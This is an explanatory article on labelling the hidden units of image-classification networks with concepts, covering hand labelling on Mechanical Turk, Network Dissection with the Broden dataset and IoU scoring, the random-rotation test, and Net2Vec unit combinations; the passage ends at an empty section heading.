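# Automated concept labels for hidden units in vision networks, and how the concepts develop during training

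## Hidden units, concepts and the first labels given by hand

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and outputs a category, such as "kitchen" or "terrier". Most classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers that each compute new numbers from the numbers in the layer below. The layers between the pixels and the answer are called hidden layers, and their individual elements are hidden units, or neurons. Training adjusts these units to improve the final answers, and nobody chooses or knows in advance what each unit will respond to. Some units turn out to respond to things people have words for, such as red, stripes, a wheel or a lamp. Researchers call such a nameable property or thing a concept. Since about 2014 they have been matching units to concepts, at first by hand and later automatically, and they have also tried to find out when in training the matches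 appear.

### From an image to an activation map

Much of the early work used AlexNet, a network from 2012 with five convolutional layers. In the version that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the first layer, conv1, has 96 filters. Each filter is a block of weights that covers 11 by 11 pixels. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. It then shifts the filter four pixels at a time and repeats the calculation across the whole image. Each filter produces a grid of 55 by 55 values, called an activation map. If the weights are positive along a diagonal and negative on both sides of it, the map has high values where the image shows a bright diagonal line and zeros where it shows a blank wall. The filter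 and its map count as one unit because the same weights produce every value in the grid.

A pooling step then shrinks the map to 27 by 27 by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Each filter of the second layer, conv2, runs over many of the shrunken maps together, so a conv2 unit can respond to a combination of lines, such as a corner or a lattice. The fifth layer has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 map. The layers after that are fully connected, and each of their units gives one value for the whole image instead of a map.

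The receptive field of a single value in a map is the patch of the image that can affect it. The field widens with depth, the number of layers between the pixels and the unit. Calculated from the architecture, it is 19 pixels across after the first pooling step and 195 after the last, which is most of the picture. Zhou and colleagues expected the effective size to be smaller, and measured it. They took images that strongly activated a unit, made about 5,000 copies of each, hid a different small patch in every copy and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last pooled layer, pool5, the region that mattered was only 72 pixels across on average in one of their networks. This is about a third of the picture's width, which is enough to fit a lamp or a pillow but seldom a whole bedroom.

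The weights above conv1 are nearly impossible to interpret directly, so researchers study a unit through its responses. They run a large set of images, called the probe dataset, through the trained network and rank the images by how strongly the unit responds. The highest-ranked images are the unit's top-activating images. The probe dataset in the 2014 study held about 200,000 images, roughly half of scenes and half of single objects. If a probe dataset contains no lighthouses, researchers can't use it to discover that a unit responds to them.

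### One concept, several or none

The top-activating images of a unit do not always have one thing in common. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. The first could be described as a detector of four-legged animals. The second is harder to name, although a shared shape may explain its responses. Other units match no available label, either because their pattern has no name or because the name is missing from the concept set, the list a labelling method can choose from.

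A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a layer having to represent far more concepts than it has units. The network then spreads each concept over several units, and each unit helps represent several concepts. A layer can contain both polysemantic units and units with a single meaning, possibly because the most frequent or important concepts each get their own unit.

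If concepts are spread across units, researchers can look for them in combinations of units. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a small number of active parts, each corresponding to one direction, called a feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes these autoencoders as a tool for recovering single-meaning features from superposition. Researchers have recently begun to follow such features through training.

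Vision transformers, the other main family of image networks, cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of several hundred numbers. Instead of using sliding filters, each hidden layer first mixes information between the patches, a step called attention, and then processes each patch's list separately. A unit here is one coordinate of a layer's output list, such as the 300th number. Its values at all the patches again form a grid, but attention can bring in information from anywhere in the picture, even in the first layer, so the position of a high value is a weaker clue to what caused it. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored individual units of this kind and autoencoder features on how closely each corresponds to a single meaning. Autoencoders with more features produced more features with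 a single meaning.

### Training, ImageNet and Places

A network starts with random weights. In each iteration, it processes a batch of training images, often 256, and the training algorithm compares its outputs with the correct categories and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. An epoch is one pass through all the training images. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers examine the same unit at different points in training. In fine-tuning, a network trained on one task continues training on another.

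Two collections of images recur in this work. The version of ImageNet that most studies use has 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 object categories, many of them animals. Places, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a collection of scenes. Its Places205 edition has 2.4 million pictures in 205 categories such as kitchen, living room and coast, and Places365 has 1.6 million in 365. At 256 images per batch, one epoch on Places205 is roughly 9,400 iterations. A Places label applies to the whole picture and does not identify the objects in it, such as a stove in a kitchen.

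### The hand-labelling study

In a 2015 conference paper, Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNet trained on Places205 with the same architecture trained on ImageNet. They first tested which objects the scene network relied on. Using pictures in which people had outlined every object, they deleted one object at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the correct category's score least, until the network misclassified the picture. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom pictures, paintings in 81% of art gallery pictures, and bookcases in 96% of bookstore pictures. The network's classifications evidently depended on objects, but this did not establish that any single unit responded to them.

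The team asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to label the units. Each worker saw 60 top-activating images for one unit, cropped to the region where the activation was high, and typed in the theme they shared. The worker then marked the images that did not fit and placed the theme in one of six groups: simple element, colour, material or texture, shape, object, or scene. Each set also contained three decoy images on which the unit had scored very low, and workers had to reject these before they could submit. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. Zhou's lecture slides, *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give examples from pool5: a lamp unit with 84% precision, a legs unit with 96% and a pool table unit with 70%. The study's threshold for an object detector was 75%, so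 the pool table unit falls just short.

In both networks, the early layers had mostly simple themes and the late layers had more objects and scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give the clearest counts by layer in a later paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They had raters check the written descriptions for the Places205 network and kept only the units whose descriptions the raters confirmed.

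| Layer | Units | Description accepted | Colour or texture | Object | Objects as share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 2% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 9% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 28% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 33% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 45% |

The two object units in conv1 are doubtful. A filter 11 pixels wide can hardly cover an object, and people easily read things into small patches. When other raters judged the object labels, they approved 50% at conv1 and 90% at conv5. The total for the last layer also varies with the source and the counting method. The 2014 paper reports 115 units in pool5 that do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do, while Zhou's slides give 151. (Pool5 has the same 256 units as conv5, with smaller maps.) These counts are approximate, and they put the share of units in that layer that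 responded to objects somewhere between 45% and 59%.

Even the lowest of these figures was surprising, because the network had received no object labels and could have told scenes apart by texture or overall layout, as several earlier recognition systems did. The comparison with ImageNet made the result more surprising, because only 59 of the 256 pool5 units in the network trained on object labels counted as object detectors on the slides. Zhou and colleagues had a good explanation. Objects are the natural parts of a scene, and many scenes share them. The natural parts of an object are much less clear, since a network may divide a face into parts that don't correspond to eyes and noses. An ImageNet network may therefore detect fragments without names in its middle layers and assemble whole objects only near the output.

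The choice of objects fits this account. The scene network had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, with each lamp unit tuned to a different type of lamp. The number of units per object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene pictures, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative clue. The network had mostly learned to detect objects that help to tell one kind of place from another. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a consistent result using automatic labels and a different architecture. It found units for 51 object classes in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper network trained on Places365.

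Precision over 60 images measures how many of a unit's strongest responses were to lamps. It leaves out lamps further down the ranking, to which the unit may not have responded at all, so it can't show whether the unit should be called a "detector". The 2014 study did test its units on 8,220 fully annotated pictures, with a score that also penalises missed objects, and the results ran from 81% for a bed unit to 13% for a wardrobe unit. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded AlexNet's responses to 721,536 ImageNet photographs. They found that even the most selective units missed many images of their preferred class, responded to many images of other classes, or both, and concluded that such networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. Part of the disagreement with the hand labels comes from the scoring,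 because they scored the AlexNet units against ImageNet's categories, and a unit for wheels will do badly on any single category of vehicle. But they found the same faults in units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that others had already named object detectors. It is safer to take the hand labels as evidence that a unit's strongest responses often share a theme people can name, and to test separately how the unit responds to other images.

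### What hand labelling cost

People had one real advantage as labellers, which was that they didn't need a fixed list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that no dataset has labels for everything from edges to scenes. They also noted that some units respond to things like the top two-thirds of a face, which a person recognises at once but no list of concepts includes.

Labelling units by hand took a lot of labour. AlexNet's convolutional layers have 1,376 units, so at 60 images per unit one worker would have to look at more than 82,000 images to label them all, and the 2017 paper describes three raters per unit. AlexNet is also small compared with the networks of more than a hundred layers that were already in use by then. Both that paper and Zhou's slides call the manual approach "not scalable". Studying training takes even more work, because labels apply to only one set of weights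 and the units have to be labelled again at every checkpoint.

Human judgement is still used, mostly to check labels that a program has produced. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to evaluate a label is still to show raters the inputs that activate the unit most. These checks are still expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimated that a large comparison of five labelling methods would cost $108,000 by ordinary means, and reduced the cost to $720, partly by choosing more carefully which images the raters saw.

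Bau and colleagues removed the worker from the naming step. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had already marked the concepts, and used a program to measure how much each unit's active region overlapped with the regions marked for each concept.

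## Network Dissection: scoring each unit against 1,197 labelled concepts

Their method, Network Dissection, scores a unit as if it were segmentation software, which marks the pixels of a picture that belong to a given thing. If a unit detects lamps, its activation map should be high where people have outlined lamps and low elsewhere. Bau and colleagues measured this agreement for every convolutional unit and every concept in Broden. For AlexNet's 1,376 convolutional units and 1,197 concepts, this makes about 1.6 million pairs to score. The scoring takes little computation because the network processes each picture only once and needs no further training. The team likened the procedure to how neuroscientists study what a biological neuron represents.

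### The Broden dataset

Broden is short for "broadly and densely labeled". Five existing datasets supplied most of its labels. ADE contributed scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context added more objects and Pascal-Part more parts, while OpenSurfaces supplied materials and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures such as "swirly" and "chequered". For colours, a program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names, following earlier research on how people name colours. In their conference slides, Bau and colleagues put the total at 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts.

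| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts by category add up to 1,376, perhaps because some words appear in more than one category. (That AlexNet has the same number of convolutional units is a coincidence.)

The five datasets used different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged their labels until each concept corresponded to an English word. They combined labels that shared a synonym, ignoring 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also dropped words for position, such as "left" and "top", and any label with fewer than ten images.

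A pixel can have several labels. Network Dissection gives the example of a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg". In Broden, this pixel counts as "cat", together with cats from the other datasets, and also as "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture, so every pixel in a picture of a street, including the sky, counts as "street".

### How the program scores a unit

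The program first determines where a unit counts as active. A conv5 unit in AlexNet produces 169 values per picture, or about 10.7 million over the whole of Broden. The program sets the unit's threshold at the value that only 0.5% of these exceed, so the unit counts as active at about 53,500 locations. That averages less than one per picture, but a good lamp unit would have many in pictures with lamps and none in most other pictures. Each unit gets its own threshold because one unit's activations may typically be ten times as large as another's, and a common threshold would make the first look active almost everywhere.

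A 13 by 13 map is too coarse to compare with outlines drawn on a photograph, so the program enlarges it by bilinear interpolation. It places each map value at the centre of its receptive field and gives every pixel in between a weighted average of the nearest values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's active region.

The next step compares the active region with the region that people marked for a concept. Let M(x) be the set of active pixels in picture x and L(x) the set of pixels labelled with the concept. The score of the unit for that concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

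IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels in a set. The numerator is the number of pixels that are both active and labelled, and the denominator is the number that are active, labelled or both. Network Dissection sums each count over many pictures before dividing, so the score for "lamp" falls when a picture contains lamps but the unit is inactive, or when the unit is active in a picture without a lamp. IoU therefore reflects errors that precision over 60 top-activating images leaves out, although it doesn't count responses below the threshold.

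For each concept, the program uses only pictures that have at least one label from the same category. It scores "curtain" on pictures with object labels and "striped" on pictures with texture labels. This is because a photograph of striped fabric from the texture dataset, for example, has no object labels, so if a curtain unit responds to it, there is no way to tell whether the response is a mistake.

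Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeded 0.04. Many units pass this cut-off for more than one concept, and the program then keeps only the label with the highest score. A unit that responds to cats' legs might score 0.09 for "leg" and 0.06 for "cat", so it would be labelled "leg", with no mention of cats. The number of different labels in a layer is its count of unique detectors, which the team used to compare networks.

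Suppose a unit's active region totals 500,000 pixels across all the relevant pictures, lamps cover 400,000 pixels, and the two regions share 100,000. The union is 500,000 plus 400,000 minus 100,000, or 800,000 pixels, because the shared pixels should count only once. The IoU is 100,000 divided by 800,000, or 0.125. Lamps make up 20% of the active region, and the unit covers 25% of the total lamp area. That would be a respectable score for this method. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, the slides show a car unit with an IoU of 0.13 and a road unit with 0.15.

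### The ceiling on the score

Because every unit is active on the same small share of pixels, its score also depends on how much of the pictures a concept covers. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels in the relevant pictures and the concept covers a larger share, p. The overlap is at most the active region, 0.005 of the pixels, and the union is at least the concept's region, p, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/p. If p is 0.125, the highest possible score is 0.04. A concept that covers an eighth or more of the pixels can therefore never have a detector, even if every active pixel lies inside it.

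The score is also limited for very small concepts. If p is below 0.005, the overlap is at most p and the union is at least 0.005, so the score can't exceed p/0.005. For a concept that covers 0.1% of the pixels, the maximum is 0.2, because the unit has to be active on 0.5% of the pixels and at least four-fifths of that region must lie outside the concept. If a concept covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, no unit can pass the cut-off.

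The same formula gives the share of a unit's active region that must lie on the concept for the IoU to reach 0.04.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of active region needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

The cut-off is lenient for small things and very strict for large ones. It affects colours most, because the eleven colour names divide all the pixels between them and the average colour therefore covers one eleventh of the pixels, or 9.1%. A unit would need about three-quarters of its active region on such a colour to count as a detector, compared with 7% for the lamps in the example above. The most common colours may well cover more than an eighth of the pixels, in which case no unit could count as a detector for them. Finding no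 detector for a common colour is therefore only weak evidence that the network has no unit for it.

The same difficulty applies to large objects and surfaces, such as sky or walls. A unit-by-unit report on AlexNet's conv5 from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the team worked, lists six tree units with scores between 0.04 and 0.06 and a car unit with 0.19. The car unit may match its concept more exactly than the tree units match theirs, but trees usually fill more of a picture than cars, so the ceiling could account for part of the difference.

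The derivation assumes that a unit is as active on the pictures of the relevant category as it is on Broden as a whole. Zhou, Bau and Torralba's *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* makes clear that the threshold guarantees the 0.5% only for the whole dataset. For colours the assumption is nearly exact, since every picture has colour labels, though interpolation can change the active area a little. The assumption is less safe for textures. A unit for stripes might be active on 2% of the pixels in the texture pictures, and the ceiling for a concept that covers an eighth of those pixels would then be 0.16 instead of 0.04.

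The 0.5% threshold was a deliberate choice. In the longer follow-up paper, Zhou and colleagues relabelled AlexNet's conv5 units using thresholds between 0.25% and 4%. They found fewer objects with thresholds tighter than 0.5%, while looser ones gave more units labels for colours, textures and other general concepts. For example, the best label at a loose threshold was "brown" for both a unit sensitive to paintings and one sensitive to horses, and only the tight threshold distinguished them.

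The ceiling helps to explain this result. When the share of pixels on which a unit counts as active rises from 0.5% to 4%, the highest possible score for a concept that covers an eighth of the pixels rises from 0.04 to 0.32, and common colours can compete with objects. But the labels also reflect real differences between a unit's strong and moderate responses. The horse unit responds most strongly to horses and moderately to brown things in general. "Horse" is the right label for the top 0.5% of its activity, and a different threshold would give a different label that is also correct.

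### How people rated the labels

Zhou and colleagues returned to the AlexNet from the hand-labelling study to test whether the labels made sense to people. For each unit, they used the most common description if the three people who had described it agreed, and the most confident description if they did not. They compared only units with confirmed descriptions.

Raters on Mechanical Turk saw fifteen images for a unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and a word or short phrase. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Labels chosen by the program and phrases written by people appeared in random order, and the raters did not know the source of each. The table gives the percentage that the raters accepted, first for the program's labels and then for the human descriptions. Each row after the first covers one category of units.

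| Units | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37 / 82 | 56 / 76 | 54 / 83 | 59 / 82 | 71 / 91 |
| Colour | 44 / 92 | 53 / 80 | 55 / 82 | 42 / 84 | 67 / 100 |
| Texture | 26 / 68 | 58 / 81 | 42 / 83 | 54 / 81 | 39 / 96 |
| Material | none | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 89 / 78 | 75 / 100 |
| Part | none | none | 85 / 92 | 71 / 94 | 75 / 88 |
| Object | 0 / 50 | 59 / 68 | 57 / 84 | 65 / 83 | 75 / 90 |
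| Scene | none | 50 / 25 | 53 / 67 | 29 / 71 | 86 / 81 |

The program did best in conv5, where raters accepted 138 of its 194 labels. Bau and colleagues called these labels comparable to people's, which is generous given a gap of 20 percentage points. In conv1 the raters rejected nearly two-thirds of the program's labels. Bau and colleagues attributed this to Broden, which had the colours and textures to match good interpretations for only a minority of these units. The ceiling on common colours may have contributed, since people identified 36 of the 57 units in that comparison as colour units.

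The test favoured the human descriptions, because it included a unit only if raters had already approved a person's description of it. The second figure in each cell therefore mainly measures how consistently people agree with one another, and is more an upper limit than a competing score. The test also leaves out the 62 conv5 units without a confirmed description, for which the program's labels could be better or worse.

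Some of the cells contain very few units. The program beat the human descriptions for scenes in conv5 and for materials in conv4, but by only one unit each. The zero for objects in conv1 is based on only two units. The weak result for textures in conv5 is more informative because it covers 23 units, of which the program named 9 acceptably and people named 22. The program may have done poorly here because only the texture dataset has texture labels, so it had to judge these units on a few thousand pictures of textures, although the network had learned from scenes.

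A rejected label isn't necessarily wrong, and two different labels can both be correct. For one conv4 unit, the program assigned the label "crosswalk", while people had written "horizontal lines". Both can describe the same patches, because a crosswalk is made of parallel painted stripes. Broden has texture labels only for the pictures in its texture dataset, so the pixels of a crosswalk in a street picture can have the label "crosswalk" but no texture label. The program can therefore score the unit on how well it detects crosswalks in street pictures, but not on how well it detects lines there.

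If the unit also responded to pictures of window blinds or bookshelves, "horizontal lines" would be a better description than "crosswalk". Such responses lower the IoU for "crosswalk", but the program may still choose that label if every other concept scores lower. For another conv4 unit, by contrast, people named an object, windows, and the program chose a texture, "chequered". The top label does not show in either case that the unit responds only to the thing named, and later researchers have developed stricter tests for this.

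### Are the scores too low?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben doubts that individual units represent human concepts at all. He objects that even the best examples in the 2017 paper have an IoU of only about 30%, and that the paper doesn't justify its cut-off of 0.04. He adds that in ResNet, which is much deeper than AlexNet and the most interpretable network by the paper's measure, only a small fraction of units pass even this cut-off, and that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit.

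His description of the scores is accurate. Bau and colleagues' project page shows thirty units from ResNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293 and a median of about 0.14. The team chose which units to display, so typical units presumably score lower. The slides include a unit from another network, DenseNet, with a score of 0.327.

However, the scores are low partly because of how IoU is calculated. If half of a unit's active region lies on a concept and the unit covers half of the concept, the IoU is only one third. The ceiling lowers the score further for every concept that doesn't cover 0.5% of the pixels. Each value in a conv5 map also stands for a block of the picture about 17 pixels wide, which makes it hard to follow the outline of an object such as a lamp. Zhou and colleagues add that a unit may not be centred in its receptive field, which can shift the enlarged map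 by a few pixels.

The 0.04 cut-off is at least eight times the IoU expected from random overlap. In the lamp example, the active region of 500,000 pixels would be 0.5% of 100 million, and the lamps would cover 0.4%. If the active pixels were scattered at random, about 2,000 would fall on lamps and the IoU would be 0.002. Larger concepts score higher by chance, but never more than 0.005, the score for a concept that covers every pixel. The comparison is rough because the program picks the best of 1,197 concepts, and some will fit a unit by luck, especially those with only ten or twenty images.

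The cut-off may be too strict for some units. According to the MIT CSAIL report, 99 of the 256 units in an AlexNet's conv5 reach 0.04, while raters in the human check accepted 138 labels. The report seems to describe a different training run from the one in the human check. But if a similar number of units reached 0.04 in both runs, raters must have accepted the labels of several dozen units that scored below it.

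Bau and colleagues defended the cut-off in 2017, writing that a different value would change the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. This is a good defence for comparing networks, but it doesn't answer Freiesleben's complaint about individual units, because the ranking could be stable even if each network had many weak labels. It also doesn't address the fact that a unit needs a very different degree of accuracy to reach 0.04 for a lamp than for a colour. The score is more useful than the yes-or-no verdict, and most useful for comparing units that have the same label.

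Freiesleben's remark about the small fraction of units in ResNet is harder to accept. Zhou and colleagues count 774 object detectors among the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on Places, so objects alone account for more than a third of the layer. Freiesleben's point about the share of concepts that match a unit is better supported, but it isn't clear why a network should have a unit for every word in Broden. The hand-labelling study found that a scene network mostly learns objects that help it tell scenes apart, and many of the 1,197 concepts would be of little use for that.

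### Concepts that Broden lacks

The program can only choose labels that are in the dataset. Bau and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a unit matching a concept people understand will still score badly if Broden doesn't include that concept. They said future versions would contain more concepts. A larger list would help with missing nouns, but Zhou and colleagues also mention concepts that are difficult to name, such as the corner of a room. Annotators would have to think of such a concept before they could outline it in thousands of pictures.

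Units that are more specific than any available label can also score low. The follow-up paper gives the example of a unit that detects the leg of a wooden stool. Most pixels labelled "chair" belong to seats, backs and other kinds of chairs, so the unit covers only a small part of them and its IoU for "chair" is low. It may fall below the cut-off and count as uninterpretable, even though it is more specific than many units that pass. A low score can therefore mean either that a unit responds to nothing in particular or that it responds to something very specific.

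If the concept a unit detects is missing from the labelled set, the unit can also get a wrong label instead of no label, provided another concept overlaps well enough. The cut-off of 0.04 makes this fairly easy for small concepts, because less than a tenth of the active region has to lie on the labelled thing. A person looking at the top-activating images may notice that the label doesn't fit, as the raters did for nearly three in ten of the conv5 labels.

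Network Dissection can miss a concept that a network spreads over several units, because it scores units one at a time. Four units that each respond to a different aspect of a bicycle may all fall short of the cut-off, even though together they pick out bicycles well. Adding words to Broden would not fix this. Zhou and colleagues list the problem among the limits of their method. They studied single units to learn how far a network separates concepts, which depends on whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do.

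## Counting concepts: the rotation test and comparisons between networks

To compare units with mixtures of units, Bau and colleagues scored each layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. A detector is a unit whose best IoU exceeds 0.04. They counted concepts rather than detectors because many detectors can have the same label. Freiesleben points out that up to 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", and together these add only one to the total. In the follow-up paper, Zhou and colleagues also divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer, to allow for the layer's size.

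The three figures can rank networks differently, as two invented layers show.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 200 | 500 |
| Detectors | 120 | 100 |
| Unique detectors | 40 | 60 |
| Unique detectors divided by units | 20% | 12% |

Layer A has more detectors and the higher ratio, but layer B covers 50% more concepts. The number of unique detectors is more useful to someone who wants to know how many kinds of things a network picks out, while someone who plans to inspect units one at a time might care more that 60% of the units in layer A have a label, against 20% in layer B. Zhou and colleagues used the number of unique detectors as their main measure because it better reflects the diversity of concepts.

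*Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses "unique detectors" differently, to mean the channels that score at least 0.04, so 37 airplane units count as 37 unique detectors. It reports more of them in every layer of a ResNet34 trained to keep its filters dissimilar.

### The rotation test

At each location in an image, AlexNet's conv5 layer produces 256 values, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Other sets of axes would describe the same point equally well. Bau and colleagues considered two explanations for why so many units match concepts. Nameable concepts might lie along most directions in the space, in which case any other set of axes would match about as many. Or directions that match concepts might be unusual, and training might align them with the units.

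In 2017 the default assumption was that most directions in a layer's activation space would be as interpretable as single units. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had looked at the images that most strongly activate random mixtures of units and found no difference in interpretability between these mixtures and single high-level units.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes. A small example with two units, one for lamps and one for cars, shows what a rotation does. Turning both axes by 45 degrees gives two mixtures:

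- 0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × car
- −0.71 × lamp + 0.71 × car

At a lamp, where the lamp unit has the value 10 and the car unit 0, the mixtures have the values 7.1 and −7.1. At a car, both have the value 7.1. The mixture with two plus signs is high for both lamps and cars, so its IoU with either concept falls. The other mixture is high only for cars, so the rotated pair has a good detector for cars but none for lamps. Anyone who knows the rotation angle can still recover the original values exactly.

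Each mixture contains some of all 256 units. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. To choose a rotation at random, the team filled a 256 by 256 matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes each column in order, subtracts its components along the earlier columns, and scales the remainder to length 1. The result is an orthogonal matrix, Q, whose columns are at right angles to one another. This procedure makes every rotation equally likely. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it doesn't discard information or stretch any direction.

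The team then scored the 256 mixtures against Broden as if they were units. In an AlexNet trained on Places205, the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts the layer matched but not how many.

They also tried partial rotations. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of 128 turns, each in its own plane, so a program can apply half of it by turning every plane through half its angle. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation got larger. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The count fell for both, but more for the Places network, which had more detectors to begin with. Even Freiesleben accepts that this experiment shows the alignment is not random.

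The experiment may also explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. One of the mixtures that Zhou and colleagues displayed, for heads, had top-activating images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. A few top images can look coherent for almost any direction, and the difference appears only when the score includes the rest of the images.

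### Why the rotated network can give the same answers

Let f(x) be the conv5 activations for picture x, and let g be the rest of the network, so that its output is g(f(x)). The rotated activations are Qf(x). For any rotation, the transposed matrix Qᵀ reverses the effect of Q, so QᵀQ leaves every point where it was. Now replace the upper part of the network with a version that reverses the rotation first, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). Then

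g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

and the new network gives the same output as the old one for every picture. It is exactly as accurate, but its rotated layer has only a fifth as many unique detectors.

This proves that an equally good upper part exists, but ordinary training might not find it. Zhou and colleagues checked this with an AlexNet trained on Places365, which had an accuracy of 50.3%. They froze every layer up to pool5, reset the three fully connected layers above it to random weights and trained those again. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with pool5 unchanged and to 51.7% with pool5 randomly rotated. The first fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which can also reverse the rotation without loss, and training evidently found a solution about as good. Accuracy and the number of units that match concepts therefore can't be used as measures of each other.

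The training objective does not reward a network for having nameable units. One likely reason the units' axes are special is the activation function, the step that replaces negative sums with zero. It acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' axes different from all other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) presents evidence for this from networks with new activation functions that favour a different set of axes. After training, the activations clustered around those axes instead of the usual ones. This is evidence of where activations gather, not of what the axes mean. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) likewise notes that a favoured axis need not have a single meaning.

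### When a combination does better than a unit

The rotation test compares units with random mixtures, so it does not show whether some carefully chosen mixture would match a concept better than any unit does. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) examined this question in *Net2Vec*, using Broden and mostly an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

For each of the 682 concepts with outlined regions, Fong and Vedaldi found the single unit with the best IoU. They then learned a set of weights for the same concept, one per unit in the layer. They turned each unit's activation map into a mask of ones and zeros, using the same 0.5% threshold as Network Dissection, then multiplied the masks by their weights and added them up. A pixel counts as part of the concept if the sum is above zero. The second task was to detect whether a picture contained the concept at all, using each unit's average activation over the picture.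 This task also included textures and most scenes, for a total of 1,189 concepts. Fong and Vedaldi measured the results on pictures they had not used to learn the weights. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
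| Deciding whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look because a single unit is a combination in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so learned weights should never do worse unless the learning goes wrong. It mostly went wrong when there was little to learn from. Of the 133 concepts on which the combination lost at conv5 in the second task, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. In the outlining task, the combination mostly failed on concepts with few examples or on objects that covered less than 1% of the picture.

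The size of the improvement is better evidence. In networks trained with labels, combining units raised the scores two- to fourfold. The best dog unit also scored zero on many pictures of dogs, often because its activation never reached the threshold, while the combination gave useful outlines for most of them.

Combinations' advantage over single units in outlining concepts may be partly an effect of the threshold. Each unit is active on only 0.5% of the pixels, which limits its maximum IoU with large concepts. A combination can cover a much larger area because it includes the active regions of many units. Colours have some of the lowest maximum IoUs for single units, and their results fit this explanation. Combinations beat single units by up to four times on colours, and performance peaked at 128 units, compared with 8 for materials and parts and 16 for objects. These results therefore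 don't establish that AlexNet spreads "red" over 128 units.

The ceiling can't explain the results of the second task, which used no threshold. Most categories needed up to about 50 units to reach their best performance, and scenes needed about 15. Fong and Vedaldi were right that one unit seldom contains all of a layer's information about a concept.

They also found that different concepts can share a unit. One conv5 unit responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In conv1, about 15% of the units were the best available match for 20 or more concepts in the outlining task. Some sharing was inevitable in that layer because there were nearly 11 concepts per unit on average.

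### How both results can hold

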